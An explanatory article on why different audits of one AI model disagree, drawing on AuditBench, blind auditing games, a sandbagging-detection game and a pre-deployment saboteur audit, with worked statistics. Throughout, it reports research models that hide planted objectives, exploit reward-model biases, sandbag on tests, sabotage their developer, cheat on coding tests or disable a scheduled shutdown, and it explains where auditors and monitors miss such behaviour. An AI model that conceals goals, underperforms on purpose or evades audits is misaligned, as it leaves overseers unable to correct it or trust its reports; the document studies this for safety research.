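# Why auditors of the same AI model reach different results

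## What it means for two audits of one model to differ

A model audit is an open-ended investigation of an AI model for unwanted behaviour and its causes. The auditor can be a person, a team or an AI agent, meaning a model that plans and carries out a task by itself. Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model, an audit lets the auditor decide where to look, what to follow up and when to stop, so two auditors of the same model may write different reports. One may describe a political bias that the other never came across, or warn of a trait the model does not have.

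Anyone who acts on a single audit assumes that another auditor, or the same auditor on another day, would have reported similar results. This assumption can be tested empirically, but stating it precisely requires some terminology and a little arithmetic.

### What an auditor gets and hands back

Auditors usually have at least chat access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could write the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and send messages over several turns, about what a person can do in a chat window.

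Some auditors have more access than others. Some can use prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the model's reply and seeing how the model continues. An auditor with access to activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, can use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks those numbers down into features people can interpret, or an activation oracle, a second model that describes activations in ordinary language. An auditor who also has the training data can search it for material that would teach the model a bad habit. Auditors can't always count on having any of this access. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to disclose their own objectives, lists as an advantage that its technique works without activations, training data or prefilling.

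Reports also differ in form. In *AuditBench*, the agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), and must then narrow its findings to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead gives the share of audits in which the model attempted or carried out a clear violation. The developer ran 20 automated audits in each of 16 scenarios. In one scenario, the model can find a scheduled shutdown that it could disable.

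Scoring an audit report requires knowing the right answer, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Forensic science has the same difficulty. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) pointed out in its 2016 report on forensic methods that casework cannot yield reliable error rates, because nobody independently knows who left the print. AI researchers get round this by planting a known behaviour in the model themselves. According to *Spilling the Beans*, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced the "alignment audit" in this form: they trained a model on a reward signal it could exploit, then judged auditing techniques by how well the techniques helped people diagnose the result.

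The planted behaviours in *AuditBench* range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess, since a model that admits everything when asked would make the test trivial. They acknowledge that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose diffusely in ordinary training. Catch rates from such tests may well overstate how often auditors would find behaviours that were not planted.

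### Four points where audits part

*A Hierarchy of Expert Performance* (Dror, 2016) separates what experts observe from what they conclude. A doctor observes that a patient is pale and disoriented with a blood pressure of 90/60, and then decides what is wrong and what to do. If two doctors disagree, it matters whether they observed different things or drew different conclusions from the same observations, because observing more accurately does not correct faulty inference.

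Two audits of the same model can differ in what the auditor examined, what the auditor noticed, what the auditor concluded, and how a grader scored the result. What the auditor examined can differ because a model auditor has to generate most of the evidence by choosing what to ask, whereas a fingerprint examiner receives it. Scoring applies only when the audit is a test and someone grades the report afterwards.

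Examination matters most for behaviours with a narrow trigger. One *AuditBench* behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treat everybody else normally. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic sees only the normal treatment. The auditing agent rarely found this behaviour with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it a tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this lead and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

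Auditors examining the same material can notice different things. Dror describes ten fingerprint examiners who counted the characteristic features in one print and got totals ranging from 9 to 30. In *Under‐Interpretation of Neuroimaging Data in Insanity Assessment*, Frangi, Schincariol and colleagues (2025) report a criminal case in which two consultants worked from the same clinical interview, and one found no relevant symptoms while the other found paranoid and bizarre delusions. Auditors can also notice false signs of a problem. One tool in *AuditBench* alters a model's activations to push it towards honesty, and the altered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. Agents noticed these admissions and spent their effort on false leads.

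Auditors can also draw different conclusions from the same observation. One *AuditBench* model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations said so outright, yet agents that read them mistook the behavior for sycophancy. Auditors may also require different amounts of evidence. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* (Aggadi, Coon and Busey, 2025) explains that US examiners have no clear official guidance on how much evidence is enough for an identification, so each develops a private threshold. Dror cites 17 DNA experts from one laboratory who followed the same protocol and judged the same mixed sample. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called it inconclusive and one could not exclude him. Frangi and colleagues further divide conclusions into the diagnosis and its bearing on the crime. The counterpart in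 a model audit is severity, since two auditors may agree that a model flatters its users but disagree about whether that is worth reporting.

Two audits can also differ because of how they are graded, which gets less attention than it should. In *AuditBench*, an AI grader marks a run as a success if any one of the agent's ten guesses captures the planted behaviour, so the agent can invent nine problems without penalty. But it gets no credit for correctly reporting a quirk the base model already had. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, an audit counts as a violation if it scores 7 or higher, so nearly identical conduct can be classified differently if one audit scores 6 and another 7. The developer also dropped audits if the judge thought the model had recognised the test, the setup was invalid, the model never reached the decision point, or evidence of what happened was missing. If 4 of 20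 audits show a violation and a judge drops 8 of the others, the violation rate rises from 20% to 33% even though no auditor has done anything differently.

### Agreeing and being wrong

PCAST calls a method repeatable if, with known probability, an examiner gets the same result again on samples from the same sources, and reproducible if different examiners get the same result on the same samples. In an audit, repeatability is how often the same auditor gets the same result again on the same material, and reproducibility is how often different auditors get the same result on that material. When the auditor is an AI agent, "the same auditor" means the same model with the same tools and instructions.

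Neither term refers to whether an audit is correct. Judging that requires the catch rate, which is the share of audits that find a problem that is really there, and the number of false alarms, which are reports of a problem that is not there. Measuring false alarms properly requires some clean models, for which the correct report is "nothing found". *AuditBench* tests only the catch rate, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour and it allows ten guesses without penalty.

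Audits of the same model can agree often without being right often. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. One model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, and when the agent could only chat with it, the agent found the behaviour in 1 run of 16. Sixteen runs make 120 pairs, and in 105 of them the two runs agree because both missed the behaviour, so agreement was 88% with a detection rate of 6%. When the agent also had a sparse autoencoder, it found the behaviour in 8 runs, and agreement fell to 47%. With a tool that gives the model many varied openings to complete, the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs, and agreement returned to 88%. Somebody who saw only the agreement figures would conclude that the autoencoder had made the auditor worse and that the other tool had changed nothing.

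Human experts also make the same mistakes as each other. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave examiners pairs of prints whose true sources the researchers knew. No two examiners wrongly matched the same pair of prints from different fingers, but examiners frequently ruled out the same true match, so a second examiner would often have repeated the first one's mistake. If auditors of a model also tend to miss the same problems, several reports of "nothing found" are weaker evidence than they would be if the auditors' misses were independent.

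### Splitting the spread

Suppose many auditors investigate one model with one planted behaviour, and each audit counts as 1 for a find and 0 for a miss. Auditor *a* finds the behaviour with probability p_a, the share of finds that this auditor would record over many fresh attempts. The total variance of the results is

Var(p_a) + E[p_a(1 − p_a)]

where E stands for the average over auditors. Var(p_a) is the between-auditor variance, the part of the spread due to lasting differences between auditors. The other term is the within-auditor variance, the part that remains when one auditor repeats the same audit. It is largest when p_a is 0.5 and vanishes for an auditor who always finds the behaviour or always misses it.

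In a mixed pool where half the auditors have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the average is 0.5 and every auditor is 0.4 away from it, so the between-auditor variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The within-auditor variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both strong and weak auditors, which brings the total to 0.25. In a uniform pool where every auditor has p = 0.5, the between-auditor variance is zero and the within-auditor variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the total is also 0.25.

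The totals match because the total depends only on the average catch rate. If m is the average of p_a, the within-auditor term is m − E[p_a²] and the between-auditor term is E[p_a²] − m², so their sum is m − m².

In the mixed pool, the result depends almost entirely on who does the audit, so it is worth finding out which auditors are strong. In the uniform pool, the result is luck, and swapping one auditor for another achieves nothing. The value of a second auditor also depends on the pool. But if each auditor does only one audit, no statistical method can tell the pools apart, because about half the reports contain the find in either case. An auditing game is a test in which auditors who do not know the answer investigate models prepared by others. In the best-known one with human auditors, three of four teams found the planted objective, but each team did only one audit, so we can't tell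 from the result which kind of pool the teams came from.

Two audits per auditor are enough to tell the pools apart, given enough auditors. In the mixed pool an auditor gets the same result twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In the uniform pool the figure is 0.5. Two different auditors drawn at random agree with probability 0.5 in either pool. The general rule is short:

repeatability − reproducibility = 2 × Var(p_a)

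The gap between how well auditors agree with themselves and how well they agree with each other measures the lasting differences between them. In the mixed pool, this gap is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, which is twice 0.16.

The second attempt has to be independent of what the auditor learned in the first. Sheshadri and colleagues note that nobody can rerun a human auditing game with the same players once they know what the model was hiding. Ulery and colleagues waited about seven months before retesting their examiners and did not tell them that they had seen the prints before. An AI agent can start again with an empty memory.

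p_a depends on both the auditor and the behaviour. *AuditBench* tested one version of the agent with chat alone and another that could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that holds probing conversations with a model. On models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, the chat-only agent succeeded in 17 of 64 runs and the agent with Petri in 41. On models that withhold information to protect animals, the order reversed, with 60 of 64 for chat alone and 37 for Petri. The totals across both behaviours are nearly equal, at 77 and 78 out of 128, so an estimate of between-auditor variance based on overall scores will miss differences of this sort.

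### Cohen's kappa

Many studies of agreement report Cohen's kappa instead of a plain percentage. The motive is easy to see. If two auditors report "no problem" for nearly every model, they will agree nearly always, even if they never open the models. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of agreement, and P_e is the share expected if each auditor kept their own overall rate of reporting problems but assigned the reports at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

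*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) works through made-up cases that apply directly to audits. The table adapts two of these cases, replacing the observers with auditors A and B, who each examine the same 100 models.

| | Problems common | Problems rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a problem | 45 | 5 |
| Only A reports a problem | 6 | 5 |
| Only B reports a problem | 9 | 10 |
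| Neither reports a problem | 40 | 80 |
| Observed agreement, P_o | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Agreement expected by chance, P_e | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Where problems are rare, A flags 10 of 100 models and B flags 15, and they agree on 85. Chance agreement is then 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. The low kappa reflects a real disagreement about which models have problems, since both auditors flagged only 5 of the 20 models that at least one of them flagged. In a more extreme case from Shankar and Bangdiwala, each auditor would flag five models and never the same one, giving 90% agreement but a kappa of −0.05.

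Statisticians nonetheless disagree about kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* sets out the main complaints. Kappa corrects for chance using only how often each rater uses each category, so two experts who correctly say "no problem" 90 times get no credit for recognizing that there is none. It also calculates chance agreement as if raters always guessed, which they do not. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which reverses the order of the two cases, giving 0.72 where problems are common and 0.82 where they are rare. For audits, where the problems found matter far more than the items with none, the safest course is to report all four counts.

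Kappa also measures agreement between auditors, not their accuracy. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) asked five AI models to judge from a final screenshot whether another AI agent had completed a computer task, and calculated kappa for every pair of judges. The judges were old models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method still applies. On one set of Windows tasks, those two were right 71% and 75% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies could agree on anywhere from 46% to 96% of the tasks, depending on how often they err on the same ones. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement as a possible sign that the screenshot does not contain enough information to decide, which is more useful than treating it as noise.

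### Candidate causes

Different tools are an obvious possible reason for two audits to differ, and the figures above show that tools can have a very large effect. They can also make an audit worse. With the honesty tool, the *AuditBench* agent's overall success fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues call the wider problem the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool that finds the right evidence may still not help the auditor who uses it.

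Hypothesis fixation means staying with an early explanation and failing to seek or give weight to others. It can be mistaken for a lasting difference between auditors. If an auditor's first hunch is a matter of chance, the same auditor may fixate on a different explanation in the next audit, which adds to within-auditor variance.

The time available limits how many hunches an auditor can test before writing the report. A shared deadline can still widen the differences between auditors if some work faster than others.

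When people call one auditor better than another, they usually mean more skilled, and differences in skill would show up as between-auditor variance. Skill is easy to confuse with temperament. Aggadi and colleagues tested 56 fingerprint examiners and found that those with more stress, or a stronger wish for definite answers, declared more identifications. The 14 ordinary comparisons in the test all used matching prints, so examiners who were readier to declare a match would have looked more skilled.

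## Blind audits of prepared models by people

The auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025 used only one model, which was faulty, so it could not measure false alarms. Two later games added clean models as decoys.

### Four teams and one model

For the 2025 game, Marks and colleagues planted a behaviour by training their model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. A reward model scores a model's replies during training, so that the model learns to write replies that earn high scores. Because reward models have biases, a reply can score well for a feature that does nothing for the user.

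In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model from the same training documents, which describe 52 biases. Their copy recommends films at the end of unrelated answers, puts country populations in brackets and adds needless decimal places. The four teams had to work out that such habits all come from one objective, which is much harder than noticing one of them in a chat.

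Sheshadri and colleagues report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successes relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team that failed had no access to the data. This was a serious handicap because the training documents describe the biases outright, so a good search could lead almost straight to the answer.

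But the team without the data also consisted of different people, so the game cannot show whether it failed because it lacked the data or because of who was on it. Even if access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, the team without the data had a one in four chance of being that team. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists searching the training data among the keys to winning when AI agents replayed the game, which is some evidence that access mattered. Nobody knows whether the losing team would have won with the data, or whether any of the winners would have won without it.

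Even ignoring access, four attempts with three successes are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The exact 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with this result, runs from about 19% to 99%. The calculation assumes that every team had the same chance of success, which is doubtful here. The game does show that people could find the objective, because a team is very unlikely to name something so specific by luck.

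The result also applies to teams, whereas many audits have only one auditor. Suppose a team has four members, each with a 29% chance of finding the objective alone, and the team reports it whenever any member finds it. If the members work independently, the team has a 1 − 0.71⁴, or about 75%, chance of finding it. Real team members share hunches, so each member's chance would have to be higher than 29% for the team to reach 75%, but it could still be well below the team's.

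Equally good auditors can get different results in such a game by chance. One technique is to have the model continue a text that describes an AI assistant in the third person. On the original model, this revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples. If samples are independent, an auditor who draws ten has a 70% chance of seeing such information at least once. If two auditors each draw ten, there is a 42% chance that only one of them sees it.

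Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried the technique 100 times on the rebuilt model, and it almost never worked. They report the same of a second technique, in which the model writes the user's next message, but that comparison is uninformative. The second technique had worked in only 1.2% of samples on the original model, so about one success in 100 would be expected even if nothing had changed. The first technique would have made an auditor look good on the original model but would have been nearly useless on a close copy.

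### One team and five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether auditors could spot sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on a test. A model that sandbags could lead its developer to believe that the model lacks some dangerous ability. The game involved researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

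A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team from the institute had to identify the sandbaggers and the tasks they sandbagged on, and estimate the probability that each model was a sandbagger. The blue team could compare each model with a weaker reference model that it knew to be benign.

The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use deception probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of dishonesty. In the second phase it had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Nobody told the team between phases how it had done.

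| Model | Truth | Credence after phase one | Credence after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

To count as correct, a credence had to be at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model. The team had one model right after the first phase and two after the second. It would have had three right if it had called every model benign. But with only five models, even a very bad score is weak evidence that the team did worse than chance, because someone who flipped a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time.

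The team's credences look very confident, but the scoring rule encouraged this. A credence between 50% and 90% could never win, and none of the team's overall credences falls in that range. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated to improve its chances. But the scoring rule doesn't explain why the team's report after the first phase described Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, as the only model that should be deployed.

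The one correct verdict in that phase also rested partly on a mistake. The team was 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on a task where it was not, and 75% confident on the task where it was. A grader who looked only at the overall verdict would have given the team full credit.

The most instructive false alarm was Yew, a copy of the benign reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team therefore had the same model under two names, with only one marked as trusted. It found several of Yew's habits suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to the team's assumption that the untrusted models would be more capable than the reference model, which made it suspicious when one was not. An automated transcript reader made a similar error with Baobab, which had scored 49.9% on a set of hard science questions. The reader treated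 a score so close to half as a possible sign of deliberate calibration.

The team based most of its first-phase verdicts on rerunning the tests with different instructions. It expected a sandbagger's score to rise more than a benign model's, but benign models improved too, sometimes after instructions unrelated to the task. The team never found a principled way to tell suspicious gains from ordinary ones.

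This method's results were also hard to reproduce. In a practice game before the main one, a new system prompt raised a sandbagger's score on the science questions by a statistically significant 10%, but the gain did not consistently reappear when the team reran the test. An auditor who stopped after the first run would have reported stronger evidence than one who repeated it.

The deception probes pointed towards the right answer on Cedar, which scored high across many tasks and showed a more robust pattern than any other model. The team saw this but did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, because they also fired on benign models and failed a validation check on Oak. Taylor and colleagues nonetheless judge that using the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions. The tool-to-agent gap can therefore affect human auditors too, when they have the right evidence but do not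 trust it enough to act on it.

In the second phase, the team trained models on a single worked solution to a task and checked whether their scores jumped. Cedar's score jumped, and the team raised its credence from 25% to 96%. Maple's score showed no suspicious jump, so the team lowered its credence from 91% to 49%. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, and the team kept its credence at 92%, although the reference model had gained just as much on a different test.

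The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the task where Oak was sandbagging. It saw nothing suspicious in Oak on other tasks and lowered its credence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, which turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Later analysis found that training on the missed task would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The team did not train Yew at all, so its suspicion of Yew stayed at 95%, as in the first phase.

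In an informal commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom write that time pressure made the task hard. They think training might have been enough if the team had had more time and earlier methods had not already misled it. More time would have helped the same team finish its tests, but a fresh team that began with training would never have formed the mistaken view of Yew. Because one team carried its views from phase to phase, its changes of mind cannot be used to estimate repeatability.

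In the practice game, the blue team had only 40 person-hours and got four of five models right by the same rule. The red team had put little effort into its models, and the benign ones had no odd behaviors to raise suspicion. Most of the blue team's members changed between the games, which may explain some of the drop from four correct to two, but the harder models are the more likely cause.

Outside auditors might do even worse. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the more promising methods, including training and probes, need deeper access than external evaluators often get.

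### One expert and five models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the kind of audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They prepared three models that sabotage the company's work and used two benign ones as decoys. The saboteurs were overt, meaning that nobody had trained them to make the sabotage hard to detect.

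The automated tool Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman then had two hours to study the results and classify the five models. He plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits and is a co-author of both this study and Petri. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the sabotaging models and below 50% for the benign ones.

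Without Bowman, the automated audit would have identified only one of the three saboteur models. He and Petri worked from the same conversations, so the difference in their results did not come from what each examined. Petri's summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report left it out for two of the models, whose average scores were no worse than those of the benign models.

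Averaging can hide rare misconduct. If 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The scores for bizarre behaviour were especially useful to him.

The decoys also affected the comparison, because these benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models and so made the saboteurs stand out less. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated audit would have succeeded by itself if the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

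Because Bowman was the only auditor, the test provides no information about how much auditors differ. His perfect score also leaves his own accuracy uncertain. Using the same kind of exact interval as before, catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms on two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

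Some of the evidence was explicit. For instance, one model wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Most competent auditors who opened that transcript would probably have reached Bowman's verdict, so the decisive step for these two models may have been reading the transcripts and not just the summary.

Judging the benign models correctly may have taken more experience. One of them gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman treated this as a warning sign, but he found no further examples of clear sabotage and kept his credence that the model was a saboteur below 50%. A less experienced auditor might well have raised a false alarm. Even Bowman did not discover during the game that one saboteur, when given the opening words of a sentence about its next deployment, completed it with a plan to sabotage Anthropic.

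The team with 240 hours faced models that a red team had prepared to defeat it, whereas the saboteurs that one person audited in two hours often revealed their sabotage, so the results don't show that the one person was the better auditor. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtle underperformance would be much harder to detect, because an auditor might have to compare average performance over many tasks instead of finding one damning transcript. They had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

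### Few repeats and no replays

None of the three games can separate lasting differences between auditors from luck. The four teams did only one audit each. In the sandbagging and saboteur games, the auditor judged several models, but there was no other auditor to compare them with.

A better design would have several auditors each audit the same set of models, which would show whether some auditors were consistently better. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had several people audit each record of AI safety research, rather than each model. They found that single audits missed most planted flaws and that pooled audits caught more.

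Organisers cannot have the same person audit the same model again simply by waiting a few months, the way Ulery and colleagues did with their fingerprint examiners, because an auditor is unlikely to forget that a model was secretly exploiting its reward model. Withholding the official answer would not help with auditors who had found it themselves.

Taylor and colleagues have released their models and described each one in detail. This is useful for developing new methods, but anyone who has read the paper can no longer audit those models blind.

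Organisers could prepare several similar models and give each auditor a new one every time, but they would have to show that the models are equally hard to audit. Using the same training documents does not guarantee this. The rebuilt model from the four-team game was trained on the same documents as the original, yet it resisted a technique that had worked on the original.

The other obstacle is the number of auditors needed. Anthropic acknowledges that auditors vary in skill and considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. Estimating a catch rate of around 75% to within 10 percentage points would take about 72 independent audits. At 160 person-hours each, the time allowed for the first phase of the sandbagging game, the audits would take 11,520 hours, or more than six years of one person's work, and would cover only one kind of model and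 one set of tools.

Unequal access is easier to fix. Each of four teams could audit two different models, one with the training data and one without, with the organisers varying which model came with the data. Comparing each team's two audits would then separate the effect of access from the effect of the team's skill. Four teams would still be too few to estimate either effect precisely.

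## Repeated runs of AI auditors on the same model

Developers can rerun an AI auditor as often as their budget allows, each time with the same instructions and tools and no memory of earlier attempts. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for building auditing agents in 2025, since many agents can run in parallel from the same starting state.

Repeated runs of the same AI auditor on the same model can produce different results, even from identical starts. The auditor and the audited model are both language models, which normally pick each word fragment at random from a range of likely ones. Two runs may therefore open with different questions, get different answers and follow different leads. Since the auditor, its tools and the audited model all stay the same, the spread in results is within-auditor variance, which includes chance differences in both the auditor's questions and the model's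 replies.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by training four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for each of 14 behaviours. They planted the behaviour by training the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had supposedly shown it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The milder method used only examples of good concealment, and the stronger one also marked confessions as bad examples.

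The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 well behind current ones. It could chat with the audited model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of audited model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits. Each run had a budget of 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output, and ended with the agent submitting ten guesses to the AI grader.

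| What the agent had besides chat | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with inputs from a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with inputs from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with inputs from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques, with the agent's own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

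Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. In the top three rows, a second AI model writes many varied inputs, runs them all on the audited model and gives the agent the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did not raise its catch rate. Each configuration had 896 runs, so chance variation between runs would rarely move an overall rate by more than about three percentage points. The half-point differences in the middle of the table could therefore easily be chance, but the lead of the top three is far too large for that.

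How a behaviour was put into the model mattered nearly as much as the tool. Averaged over all configurations, the agent caught 51.3% of behaviours planted through documents and protected by the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% of those planted through conversations and protected by the stronger training. On these hardest models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Even with the best tool, an auditor's apparent skill would therefore have depended on which set of models it was given.

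Auditors may miss some behaviours because the model did not learn them properly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base model, Qwen 3 14B. A model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the untrained model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. The catch rates above come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than untrained Llama, but some of them might have failed this stricter test.

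### The spread between identical runs

With a sparse autoencoder, the agent identified the model's scepticism of AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it. The autoencoder picked out features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy.

The within-auditor variance for a single audit is p(1 − p), so the two cases give

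1/16 × 15/16 ≈ 0.06

8/16 × 8/16 = 0.25

Audits of this model with the autoencoder succeeded about half the time, even though the tool drew its features from the same 50 prompts in every run.

Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate of either rate. Eight successes are compatible with a true success rate of 25% to 75%, and one success with a rate of nearly zero to 30%. Sheshadri and colleagues also picked this model to illustrate a tool making a difference, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit across the whole benchmark.

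Totals over several models are harder to interpret. With Petri transcripts, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but the 64 runs covered four models, with 16 runs on each. If the 17 successes were spread evenly across the models, the within-auditor variance would be about 0.19 and most results would depend on chance. If the agent had succeeded in all 16 runs on one model and once on another, the variance would be about 0.015 and the result would depend almost entirely on which model it audited. Both cases give the same total, so estimating repeatability requires separate counts for each model.

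A tool can also make a fairly reliable auditor unreliable, as the opposite result for animal welfare shows. There, Petri transcripts cut the finds from 60 of 64 to 37. With 60 finds, the variance is at most 0.06 however they are distributed over the four models, but with 37 it can be as high as 0.24.

### Why useful tools may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues measured the tool-to-agent gap by testing each tool with and without an agent. In one test, they applied the tool directly to a model and asked an AI judge whether the output contained enough to identify the behaviour. In the other, they gave the tool to an agent and counted the agent's successes. Tools that did well on their own often added little when an agent used them.

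Repeated runs differ partly because agents leave tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. The automated version of this tool reliably exposed the behaviours of some document-trained models, but on those same models the agent with the manual version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used tools badly. When they could choose the opening words of a reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. If only some runs use a tool, auditors with the same tools carry out different audits, which adds to within-auditor variance.

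Noise can also mislead an agent. To prepare the transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on each model with 106 starting instructions and kept the 50 conversations that it scored as most concerning or bizarre. Most of the instructions gave the model an opportunity for sabotage, which has little to do with withholding information to protect animals. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the transcripts almost never raised. Every run on a model used the same saved conversations, so the runs were likely to be misled in the same way, and repeating them would not have corrected the error.

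An agent may also have the right evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the outputs needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were closely related to this behavior. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but did not check for this kind of cheating. Judging whether evidence fits a given hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the hypothesis.

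Automating the choice of inputs helps mainly when agents leave tools unused. It helps less with misleading evidence, and an agent can still misinterpret a long list of good results.

### Ten reports from one investigator

In July 2025, Anthropic had an AI investigator replay the game in which three of four human teams had found a hidden objective. The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Working alone, it succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. One of its main weaknesses was that it fixated on particular hypotheses.

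The developers raised the success rate to 42% by running many investigators in parallel and having another agent combine their findings. The combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports, each from a run of three to eight hours, so the improved result drew on about 30 to 80 hours of agent time.

If each of the ten reports had a 13% chance of naming the objective, at least one would name it about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). The combining agent succeeded in only 42% of attempts, so in many of its failures at least one report had probably named the objective. Like the AuditBench agents, it had trouble recognising which evidence mattered. Combining the reports still improved the results, which would not have happened if fixation had always led to the same wrong idea.

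The within-auditor variance also rose, from 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.11 to 0.42 × 0.58 ≈ 0.24. The combined audit's result was harder to predict because, unlike the single audit, it did not fail nearly every time.

Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, and acknowledges that this may make the results unrepresentative. The results also come from a single audited model.

Agents have since done better on this model with a new tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one AI model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The reconstruction works only if the description carries real information. Agents that could read these descriptions were better than the baselines at finding the root cause of the model's misbehaviour.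 The human team without training data had failed, but some of these agents succeeded without it, so the data was not essential for an auditor with access to activations. The descriptions sometimes contain false details about the text the model is reading.

The same kind of tool gave no advantage in a test on behaviours nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from ordinary models and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

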